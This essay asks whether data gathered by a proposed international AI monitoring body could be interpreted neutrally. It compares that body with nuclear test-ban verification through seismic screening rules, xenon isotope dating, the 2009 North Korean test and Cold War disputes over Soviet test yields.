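# Why AI monitoring data resists neutral interpretation

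## What an AI monitoring body would collect, and what a neutral reading is

Arms-control treaties often give each member a way to check on the others. For nuclear tests, states have built a worldwide network of sensors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Artificial intelligence has no treaty backed by sensors or inspectors, but researchers have begun to sketch what one would need. The test-ban network is an obvious example to follow because it has a reputation for supplying facts that rivals can share. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, expressed this belief by calling science "the antidote to suspicion" in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026).

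Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sketch an AI counterpart in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They set aside whether an AI treaty is politically achievable and ask what inspection system it would need. The first layer, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud APIs (the channels through which customers' software sends requests to a model or a rented computer), and voluntary telemetry (readings that a machine's operator agrees to pass on). In the next layer, inspectors would visit sites where the data showed an anomaly or a member state requested an inspection, and would routinely visit top-tier facilities. An anomaly in computing use would trigger an inspection automatically, without any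 state having to accuse another, because formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron.

The essay's institutional model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its technical architecture borrows from the nuclear test ban, with continuous remote monitoring first and inspectors as the backstop. The evidence comes from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, in which multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time and bilateral treaties 4.9 per cent. One advantage the essay gives for a neutral secretariat is that its findings are harder for governments to dismiss as politically motivated. That may well be right, but the figures cover only who did the inspecting, not whether the accused states accepted the findings.

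Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list where the analogy is weak. They point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a GPU cluster (a large group of linked processors) can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical weapons inspector can rely on a laboratory to identify a banned molecule. Seismic monitoring is already harder than that, because someone has to trace ground motion to an explosion before anyone can call it forbidden. The difficulty with AI is still real, and the data sources listed in the essay add to it. Electricity, chips and cloud traffic are inputs to AI development or traces of its use. Unless companies volunteer test results in their telemetry, nothing on the list measures what a finished system can do.

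### Some AI terms

Engineers build a model through a *training run*, a long computation in which software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs score better on some objective. The computation is often spread over thousands of processors. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called *inference*, which here doesn't mean inferring an event from data. Training and inference both draw power and can run on the same kinds of chip.

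Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If 10,000 processors each perform 10^15 operations a second without idling, they perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That total is the run's training compute.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a system. *Capability* is what the system can do when someone sets it up competently. It can't be measured directly, so testers infer it from an *evaluation*, a structured test such as a set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To learn whether a capability was dangerous, a monitoring body would need evaluation results as well as its power and export data.

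### Who decides what under the test ban

The diplomats who designed the test-ban monitoring system left verdicts to states. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified monitoring stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. The stations record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses the data and passes both data and analysis to states "for their assessment".

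Paragraphs 18 to 21 of the first part of the treaty's Protocol, reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), set out the Centre's mandate. The Centre must produce lists of every signal the stations detect, and bulletins of the events behind those signals, with estimated values and their uncertainties. It then applies agreed numerical screening criteria and issues a screened bulletin that leaves out events that appear to be natural or to be man-made but non-nuclear. The Centre does this "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of any event, and states remain responsible for those judgements. A state may also give the Centre its own screening criteria. The Centre will apply them to its standard products free of charge, and the output counts as that state's product.

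According to CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, software first turns each station's record into a list of detected signals, then combines the lists from the whole network in three automatic rounds. Human analysts check the results of the last round and correct them where necessary before a reviewed bulletin goes out. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, list earthquakes, non-nuclear explosions, volcanoes and meteorites as potential sources of the events in this bulletin, and note that these may resemble a nuclear explosion in size or in how suddenly they release energy. The treaty's drafters knew this, and Article IV both requires verification to rest on "objective information" and provides for measures against "possible misinterpretation of verification data relating to chemical explosions".

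The screening leaves most events unclassified. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, analyses the Centre's own archive. In most years since 2009, the reviewed bulletin has carried between 34,000 and 39,000 events. The criteria screen out about 32 per cent of them. Another 35 per cent are not considered because they fall below magnitude 3.5, and 19 per cent have too little data to score. The remaining 14 per cent, roughly 5,000 events a year, go through the criteria and stay in the bulletin. They stay because the agreed rules gave no ground for setting them aside, which is not enough to make them suspected nuclear tests. Learning more about them requires further analysis.

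The screening rules also reflect a judgment about which mistake is worse. The Centre computes a score from regional seismic waves but leaves it out of the screening, because Working Group B, the states' forum on verification, decided against a criterion that might screen out a real explosion. Users seem to prefer the less processed bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin and 15 to the screened one, which they suggest may reflect less interest in the latter. They also mention that the Centre's training courses do not cover how the screened bulletins are produced, so either unfamiliarity or distrust could explain the gap.

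The treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and AP reported in August 2026 that nine ratifications were still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The stations and the Data Centre therefore run provisionally, and the bodies that would rule on compliance do not exist yet. As a model for AI, the test ban offers a working sensor network and decision procedures that no state has ever used.

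### Five steps from a sensor to a sanction

Those decision procedures are easier to follow with five steps kept apart:

1. *Recording a signal.* A seismometer registers ground motion, or a meter registers a building's power draw.
2. *Inferring an event.* Analysts combine signals and conclude that something happened at a certain place and time, such as a magnitude 4 disturbance under a mountain or a three-month training run.
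3. *Judging the nature of the event.* Was it an earthquake, a quarry blast or a bomb? Was the model meant for drug design or for breaking into computer networks?
4. *Judging compliance.* Did the event break a rule, and who broke it?
5. *Choosing a response.* This could be a request for clarification, sanctions, or nothing.

Under the treaty, the stations record signals, the Data Centre infers events from them, and states judge what the events were. A state that suspects a violation may request an on-site inspection, whose sole purpose is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that might identify the violator. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it, and the Council has 96 hours to decide. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations to the report. The Council then considers whether anyone broke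 the treaty. The Conference of all member states can respond by suspending a member's rights, recommending collective measures, or bringing the case to the United Nations.

In its public statements, the organisation stays close to the early steps. Asked about reports of a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, Floyd (2026) replied that the network "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics of" such a test. This finding concerns signals and events, and does not rule out an explosion too weak for the network to detect.

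Under the Uppsala proposal, inspectors would set out automatically once computing use counted as anomalous, so no government would have to make a judgment or win thirty votes first. This would remove a political obstacle, but it would make the trigger formula far more important than the test ban's screening criteria. Somebody would have to define an anomaly in advance, and states that expect inspectors at their own data centres will care a great deal about the definition. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

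### What counts as neutral

A *neutral interpretation* is a reading that competent analysts with opposed interests would all reach from the same data by an agreed procedure. The interests must be opposed because allies may agree on a reading simply because it suits them all. The analysts must agree on the procedure before they see the data, or each side could pick the method that suited it. The definition concerns what analysts would conclude, which may differ from what their governments announce. If a minister denies a finding that his own seismologists accept, his denial doesn't make the data ambiguous, but it does make it harder for outsiders to tell whether they are. A reading of "insufficient data" is also neutral, though unhelpful, if every analyst reaches it by the agreed procedure.

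Equal access to data does not ensure a neutral reading of it. Article IV of the treaty entitles every member to equal, open, convenient and timely access to everything the Data Centre stores. But the Protocol allows each member to apply its own screening rules to the same bulletin, so two states can hold identical files and classify the same event differently. A state with access to the files may also lack people who can read them. CTBTO reports that 17 states have set up or revived national data centres since 2022, under a programme meant to close that gap.

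A neutral reading can still be wrong. Suppose all parties agree on a formula that converts seismic magnitude into explosive yield, but the formula is wrong for the rock at one test site. Every analyst will compute the same incorrect yield. A reading can also be accurate without being neutral. A state with a good satellite may know exactly what exploded while its rivals have no way to check. The treaty lets states use such national sources when they request an inspection, so even under the test ban, some of the evidence in a dispute may not be available to every party.

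Agreeing on what the data show is separate from agreeing on what to do. Two governments can agree that a third exploded a bomb and still argue for years over sanctions because one of them trades with that country. Such a dispute doesn't come from a fault in the seismology. Similarly, thirty Council members can vote for an inspection while interpreting the data in several different ways.

Because the five steps call for different procedures, a system can be neutral at one step and not at the next. When a magnitude 3.3 seismic event occurs under a former test site, every state receives the same waveforms and the same location with the same margin of error. But the standard screening ignores events that small, so no agreed rule covers what the event was, and each state relies on its own analysts. Similarly, two governments might trust a meter showing that a data centre drew 100 megawatts for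 90 days, but one might infer a single large training run and the other a busy inference service. Even if they settled that, they would still have to agree on what the model is for.

How much interpretation monitoring data needs depends on what the treaty prohibits. The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, so once states agree on what an event was and who caused it, there is little left to argue about compliance. An AI treaty that capped a site's power draw would be simpler still, because a meter reading would nearly settle compliance, though the cap might have little to do with danger. A treaty against dangerous capabilities would be much harder to apply, because analysts would have to agree on what a model can do and then on what level of capability is too dangerous.

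The claim that AI monitoring data resist neutral interpretation rests on a comparison with nuclear test-ban monitoring. Analysts with opposed interests can interpret test-ban signals the same way because physical laws, checked against known explosions, connect those signals to the nuclear explosions the treaty forbids. No such law connects chip counts, power use, training compute or test scores to dangerous capability, so the same analysts could not interpret AI signals the same way, no matter how good the data or how equal their access.

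## How seismic and radionuclide signals are tied to explosions

A signal has *physical grounding* when a known causal law, checked against known cases, links it to the thing a treaty forbids. For underground nuclear tests, seismology and the physics of radioactive decay each supply such a law. Both links are less clear-cut than the test ban's reputation suggests. In May 2009, the Data Centre nearly excluded a North Korean nuclear test from its screened bulletin as an earthquake.

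### Two magnitudes for one event

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward about equally in every direction. This mostly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch rock along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, mostly producing S waves, which shake rock from side to side. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, an earthquake's P waves start out at about 20 per cent of the level of its S waves. Earthquakes also generate longer waves than explosions do, because a fault is a far larger source than the cavity around a bomb.

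Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes. *Body-wave magnitude*, or mb, comes from the first P waves to arrive through the Earth's interior, at about one cycle per second. *Surface-wave magnitude*, or Ms, comes from slower waves that travel along the surface with about 20 seconds between crests. Both magnitudes are logarithms of ground motion, corrected for distance, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. The surface waves move at roughly 3 kilometres a second, which makes them about 60 kilometres long, and a slipping fault excites waves of that length much more readily than an explosion's small cavity does. An earthquake therefore tends to have a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb. On a plot of Ms against mb, earthquakes and explosions form separate clusters, with some events in between.

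Seismologists expected explosions to generate hardly any horizontal shearing waves, because an explosion pushes purely outward. They proposed using this to tell explosions from earthquakes, but in the early 1960s their instruments recorded strong shearing waves from some explosions, which made the test unreliable. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they learned to give little weight to a rule based only on theory until it had passed stringent tests on real explosions and earthquakes.

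Depth is a simpler guide. By 1988 the deepest underground nuclear explosions had been at about 2.5 kilometres, and almost no drill holes were deeper than 10 kilometres, so seismologists could call any event confidently located below 15 kilometres an earthquake. But depth estimates for shallow events can be off by several kilometres, which makes it hard to locate them with that confidence.

### Smaller events

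Comparing mb with Ms requires a surface wave strong enough to measure. *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant* (Woods, Kedar and Helmberger, 1993) identifies this as the method's limitation at long range, and the Office of Technology Assessment says serious difficulty begins below about mb 4.5 when all the stations are far away. About 2,700 earthquakes a year exceed mb 4.5 and about 21,000 exceed mb 3.5, so most of the events that test-ban monitors have to sort are in the difficult range.

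For these, seismologists use stations closer to the event and compare the heights of its P and S waves at high frequencies. An explosion puts relatively little energy into S waves, so its P/S ratio tends to be high. High-frequency waves fade over long distances, but a station within a thousand kilometres or so can pick them up from an event too weak to give a usable Ms. The crust absorbs P and S waves by different amounts in different regions, so a ratio that suggests an explosion in one place can be ordinary in another. Analysts therefore need records of known events from the same area.

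*Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025) lists regional P/S ratios among the standard tools at Blacknest, the British government's forensic seismology group. The Data Centre, by contrast, leaves its regional score, which is also a P/S ratio, out of its screening.

### Xenon

A chemical charge in rock pushes outward in much the same way as a nuclear one, so none of these measurements shows that an explosion was nuclear. Industrial blasts generally stay below mb 4.0, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, though a few reach 4.5. Mines usually fire their large blasts as a hundred or more small charges in quick succession, which spreads out the source and makes the signal look more like a small earthquake.

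To prove that an explosion was nuclear, analysts look for radioactive atoms produced by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. Coyne and colleagues point out that many of the radioactive atoms that monitoring stations can detect come only from fission. The network is designed to have 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 40 of which are also equipped to detect noble gases. Rock traps most of the particles from an underground test, but xenon, a noble gas that reacts with almost nothing, can seep out through cracks, sometimes weeks later. If the rock stays sealed, no gas escapes, so failing to detect xenon is weak evidence that no test took place.

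Analysts look for four radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about 9 hours, xenon-133m about 2.2 days, xenon-133 about 5.2 days and xenon-131m about 12 days (the "m" marks a nucleus with surplus energy). Wind dilutes them all equally, so the ratio between two of them survives the journey and changes mainly through decay. If isotope *a* decays faster than isotope *b*, then after a time *t* their ratio is

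R(t) = R₀ × e^(−(λa − λb)t)

where R₀ is the starting ratio and each λ is 0.693 divided by that isotope's half-life. The ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 halves about every 3.8 days. If a sample contains a quarter of the starting ratio, the gas is about seven and a half days old. Analysts can then check whether that age matches the time of a seismic event, which they know to within seconds, and whether the wind could have carried gas from there to the station.

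R₀ is the weak point because much of the xenon forms from radioactive iodine, which keeps decaying into xenon for hours or days after the blast. The gas keeps gaining new xenon until it escapes the cavity and leaves the iodine behind. An analyst has to assume when that separation happened, and a different assumption gives a different date.

Nuclear reactors make the same xenon isotopes as explosions. Reactor fuel fissions for months or years, so the longer-lived isotopes accumulate relative to the short-lived ones, and neutrons in the reactor destroy much of the xenon-135. This gives reactor gas a different mix from the gas of a fresh explosion, and analysts can often tell the two apart by plotting one isotope ratio against another. Gas from medical-isotope plants is harder to distinguish because these plants irradiate uranium for only a few days, which leaves a mix much closer to a bomb's.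 They then dissolve the uranium to extract molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for scans, and this releases the xenon.

Coyne and colleagues write that analysts can distinguish the fission products of an explosion from the releases of power stations and reprocessing plants. The distinction is most reliable when a sample contains measurable amounts of several isotopes. After the gas has drifted for a week or two, a station may detect only xenon-133, which leaves analysts without an isotope ratio to help identify the source. Xenon-133 still shows that fission took place somewhere, which seismometers can't show.

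### Screening as a hypothesis test

The Data Centre's seismic screening starts from the assumption, or *null hypothesis*, that an event was an explosion, and drops the event only if the data contradict this. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012), prepared for the states' forum on verification, defines the null hypothesis as the event having the characteristics of a single explosion. The analyst computes a *p-value*, the probability that a real explosion would give data at least as earthquake-like as the data observed. If the p-value is close to zero, the analyst rejects the hypothesis and screens the event out; otherwise, the event stays in.

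When the data are mb and Ms, the test usually doesn't screen out deep earthquakes, because their Ms is small relative to their mb, as it is for explosions. Some shallow earthquakes on steeply moving faults look even more like explosions. The test allows these mistakes to avoid wrongly screening out a nuclear explosion. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011) warn in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* that this opposite mistake could lead to loss of life through military provocation.

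Until its revision, the mb:Ms rule used a sloping line. Koch, in *Re-Examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives it as

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

The Centre screened out an event that lay above this line by more than an allowance for error. The current rule goes back to a 2012 paper in which Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers re-examined the criterion. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote it from the Centre's manual. The Centre now screens an event out if

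mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

where σ is the standard error of the magnitude difference. Random error exceeds 1.96σ in one direction only about once in forty cases, so the rule gives the explosion hypothesis the benefit of the doubt.

Leaving the error allowances aside, the new boundary is Ms = mb − 0.64. This raises the Ms needed to screen out an event of mb 4.0 from 2.8 to 3.36. The old and new boundaries meet only at about mb 6.2, so the revision made it harder to dismiss an explosion for nearly every event that could be in doubt.

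Alvizuri and colleagues describe how the rule classified three events at mines. One in north-west Russia had mb 4.0 and Ms 3.6, a difference of 0.4, and the Centre screened it out. One in Tennessee had no measurable Ms and was classified as having insufficient data. The third, at the Kiruna iron mine in Sweden, had mb 4.7 and was not screened out. Their slides give its Ms as 3.9 in one place and 3.0 in another, but the result is the same with either value. When Alvizuri and colleagues modelled the full Kiruna waveforms, the best fit was a source that collapsed inward, so this was a mine failure that the standard rule could not distinguish from a bomb.

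Ogden and colleagues, citing the 2012 paper, report that the mb:Ms rule screens out about 40 per cent of events as earthquakes. All the criteria together screen out only 32 per cent of the full bulletin today, presumably because it includes many events too small to score. Villagrán and colleagues find that the share screened out by all criteria rises with magnitude, from about 45 per cent just above 3.5 to 95 per cent for the largest events.

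### The North Korean test of May 2009

North Korea announced a nuclear test on 25 May 2009. The network located the event from 72 wave arrivals at 59 stations. The average body-wave magnitude (mb) was 4.5, based on readings from 45 stations, and the average surface-wave magnitude (Ms) was 3.6, based on readings from 15.

The old line for mb 4.5 was at Ms 3.43, which put the test 0.17 over on the earthquake side. Only the allowance for error kept it in the screened bulletin. According to Koch, early press releases from Vienna indicated that the event might have a significant earthquake signature and be hard to identify clearly as an explosion.

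Koch, a seismologist at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, then re-examined the surface waves. One of the 15 readings came from a station where he could not distinguish a surface wave from the noise. He also examined 14 stations that the Centre had not used for Ms, and seven gave usable readings, nearly all above 3.6. With these included, the average rose to 3.74, further onto the earthquake side. Koch concludes in *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes* (2010) that with the extra data the rule would most likely have screened out the test.

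So a better-measured Ms would have led to the wrong answer. Nearly all the high readings came from stations west and north-west of the test site. Either the explosion sent stronger surface waves in that direction or the route across Eurasia preserved them better. Koch left open which it was, but either would have affected a whole group of stations at once.

The revised rule comfortably retains the test as a possible explosion. The boundary for mb 4.5 is Ms 3.86 before any allowance for error, above both Koch's figure and the Centre's. But this doesn't independently confirm the new rule, because Anderson and colleagues trace the recommendation for its slope to the unusually large Ms of the 2006 and 2009 tests. The seismologists who changed the rule therefore already knew that it had to retain those tests.

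### One set of readings, two error models

Anderson and Selby applied two versions of the hypothesis test to the 2009 North Korean event, using readings from 27 stations with an average Ms of 3.687 and an mb of 4.62. In their calibration, an explosion's Ms is on average 1.4 below its mb. The 2009 event's Ms was only 0.93 below its mb, which is about 0.47 closer to what an earthquake would produce. An analyst's judgment of whether that difference is too large for an explosion depends on how much error they expect.

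They split the error into two parts. *Station noise* differs from one station to the next, so it shrinks as an analyst averages more of them. *Model error* is common to every station that records the event. It arises when the depth is wrong, for example, or when the rock at the site transmits waves differently from the rock in the calibration set. Averaging a thousand stations would not reduce it. The test statistic is

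Z = [(3.687 − 4.62) − (−1.4)] / √(0.15 + 0.1/27)

in which 0.15 is the variance of the model error, 0.1 that of the station noise and 27 the number of stations. Z comes to 1.19, which gives a p-value of 0.12. An explosion would look this earthquake-like about one time in eight, so the event stays in.

With the common way of computing the error, the p-value was nearly zero and the test rejected the explosion hypothesis. This is because leaving out the 0.15 and treating all error as station noise shrinks the formula's denominator from 0.39 to 0.06, which raises Z to 7.7 for the same ground motion.

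The second model is better justified, and it allows for shared errors like Koch's cluster of high stations. But an analyst who followed common practice in 2009 would not have been incompetent or dishonest. The result also depends on the size of the model error, which analysts have to estimate. If the variance were 0.075 instead of 0.15, the p-value would be about 0.05, a conventional cut-off for rejection in many sciences. Anderson and colleagues estimated the variances by repeatedly resampling 1,906 station readings, and suggested that analysts could deliberately choose a value from the high end of the results. This cautious choice would keep more earthquakes in the bulletin.

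North Korea's announcement of a nuclear test settled the matter, since a method that rejected an explosion had to be wrong. Anderson and colleagues had also calibrated their version without the 2009 test, using 59 known explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events. This calibration set differed from the one in the 2012 slides and gave a p-value of 0.15.

The physical explanation for the rule is also incomplete. In 2011 Anderson and colleagues, including Selby, called the physical basis of the comparison "quite mature". But Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, wrote that it was "still not fully understood", because the three North Korean tests up to then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb. The two statements are compatible because seismologists know why earthquakes generate relatively more surface waves, but know less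 about what sets the exact Ms of an explosion. Selby lists the explosion's yield, its depth and the weakening of P waves as they travel through the Earth as possible influences. The 0.64 in the rule is empirical.

### What made a common reading possible

A nuclear explosion in 1964 and one in 2009 are the same kind of event, so records of the first help to identify the second. Because the treaty bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, seismologists never had to adjust their methods to a changing idea of what was forbidden.

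Seismologists knew where to look because they had a causal law. Although the law had gaps, it gave them reason to expect explosions to be distinguishable from earthquakes even at a test site where nobody had yet exploded anything. An accused state could much more easily have dismissed a correlation without a mechanism as an accident of the sample.

The analysts also had a set of known explosions supplied by rival countries. *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, by Selby, Marshall and Bower, lists magnitude sources for explosions in Nevada, at the Soviet sites of Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, and in China, India, Pakistan and the French Pacific. No single government could have shaped that collection to suit itself. But the American, British, German and Norwegian seismologists quoted here work for allied countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a neutral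 reading than agreement between Washington and Moscow would be.

When methods use independent signals, one can make up for another's weakness. The rock between a test site and a seismometer does not affect xenon ratios, and a medical-isotope plant releases xenon but cannot generate a P wave. Methods that use the same waveforms are less independent, but they still help. Ogden and colleagues modelled the waveforms of all six North Korean tests and found that outward expansion made up at least half of the source in each, including the one that had nearly failed the mb:Ms rule. But when they changed the frequency filter for a collapse near the test site, the modelling misidentified it as an explosion, though with a poorer fit.

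Finally, the Centre was already using its rule, both the line and its allowance for error, before the event on 25 May 2009, so it could not have chosen the rule to implicate or clear North Korea. When seismologists found the rule inadequate, they debated slopes and variances in public, and the new formula went into a manual that applies to every country's events.

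## Cases in which states and scientists read test-ban data differently

North Korea announced its test of May 2009, so seismologists could check their screening rule against a known answer. Three other disputes began without a known answer. From the late 1970s, American officials disagreed with American seismologists about the size of Soviet tests. In 2012, a Swedish physicist argued that North Korea had secretly tested a bomb in May 2010, but seismologists could not find a blast. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which China denies. In each dispute, the parties seldom questioned the readings and argued mostly about what they meant.

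### Soviet yields under the 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, one kiloton being the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were complying with it. Seismic stations worldwide can detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the dispute concerned only the *yield*, the energy each explosion released.

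Analysts estimate yield in two steps, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. They average the magnitudes measured at many stations, then convert the average into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. American analysts fitted the formula to US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The government classified the values of A and B that it used.

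The formula needs a correction because equal explosions at different sites produce unequal magnitudes. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot, and hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan will overestimate the yields of Soviet tests there.

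American seismologists knew this before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island where the rock also absorbs relatively little seismic energy. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for the explosion's magnitude, 3.75 times the actual yield.

LONGSHOT allows a worked example without the classified constants. Because the formula is logarithmic, leaving out a correction of size b multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(b/B), which was 3.75 for LONGSHOT. An analyst who applied only half the correction would still overestimate the yield by a factor of √3.75, or about 1.94. The estimates below assume that the rock in Kazakhstan had the same effect as the rock in Alaska.

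| True yield | No correction | Half the correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kilotons (LONGSHOT) | 300 | 155 | 80 |
| 150 kilotons | 563 | 290 | 150 |

With half the correction, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would look almost twice as large as the treaty allowed.

In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, and American analysts applied it.

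In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Two months later the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) went further, accusing the Carter White House of ordering a new method of estimating yields in 1977 to avoid challenging Moscow. It said the new method had halved the estimates, and that within a year the Soviets had nearly doubled the size of their tests, which again appeared to be about 300 kilotons even under the new method.

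This argument was partly sound, because tests at a single site send their waves through much the same rock, so the bias cancels when an analyst compares them. The later Soviet tests may well have been twice as large as the earlier ones. But a ratio between two tests doesn't give the yield of either. The Heritage Foundation saw that if the later tests had been at 150 kilotons, the earlier ones must have been below 75. It rejected this possibility based on a judgment about Soviet motives, finding it incredible that the Soviets had stayed so far under the limit for almost three years. With the full LONGSHOT correction, the two groups of tests come out at about 77 and 155 kilotons, nearly the pattern the foundation had dismissed.

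The charge that the correction was a political invention is weaker. LONGSHOT had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty was signed, and the panel chose one smaller than Moscow wanted. The Carter administration may still have welcomed it.

In *Yields of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions from Seismic Surface Waves* (1984), Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated the yields another way. They calibrated the formula for Kazakhstan using surface waves, which lose much less energy to absorption in the mantle than P waves do. This confirmed a large bias between the two test sites. The seven largest Soviet explosions since 1976 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a government testing up to a limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Jack Evernden and Gerald Marsh also found the seismic evidence consistent with Soviet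 compliance.

### The meaning of a factor of two

Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. According to van der Vink and Paine, these estimates were within the random scatter expected if every true yield was at or below the limit.

American officials described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", meaning that if a country explodes 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of measurements will fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness presented this to Congress as though the Soviets could test at 300 kilotons and pass for 150. But the Soviets couldn't choose the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in forty of measuring 150 or less, with an equal chance of measuring 600 or more.

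Better methods could also shrink the random part of the error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three yield estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 if their errors are independent. Seismologists could base these estimates on P waves, surface waves and Lg waves, which travel along the Earth's crust. But adding more methods would not have removed an error they all shared, such as the wrong bias correction. To remove that error, analysts needed data from Soviet explosions of known yield.

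In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency defended the "likely violation" finding before Congress. When asked why, he said the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine object that he was treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt. Their criticism is fair, though they had a stake in the question. Both favoured a complete test ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study, which they cite as support.

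### The joint explosions of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. But the accuracy of this method also depends on the surrounding rock and on careful placement. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb can change a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons.

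In August and September 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. According to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The State Department said that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation", and added that distant Soviet seismometers, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX reading did not have to mean that the United States had cheated, because 163 is within a factor of 1.3 of a yield below 150, but American officials were asking for the same allowance that they had refused to Soviet tests.

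The Kazakhstan explosion provided a measured yield for a test in the disputed rock. The two governments had exchanged data on past tests that June, as they had agreed to do in the treaty's 1974 protocol. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and the seismic estimates agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

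Four data points are not many, and the Heritage Foundation had warned in 1984 that Moscow could supply false yields. The foundation wanted American cables at Soviet test sites, which Moscow rejected at the time but accepted four years later. Outsiders still couldn't check everything because Washington refused to release the yields of the joint Soviet test and five past ones, even though Moscow had apparently given permission.

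In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September. The end of the Cold War probably made it easier to drop the charge, so the change can't be credited entirely to the calibration.

### North Korea, May 2010

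In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer based his case on samples from four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia. Between 13 and 23 May 2010, the stations had detected radioactive xenon and substances that form when xenon decays, in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier.

A station on Okinawa had found barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140. Barium-140 can form in drifting gas from xenon-140, which has a half-life of about 14 seconds. If it formed that way, the xenon must have separated from the solid debris very soon after fission, which suggested a sudden release. The ratio of lanthanum to barium could also be used to estimate when the fission occurred. De Geer concluded that the samples were consistent with a nuclear explosion on 11 May, with a yield of perhaps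 50 to 200 tonnes of TNT, and possibly another in April.

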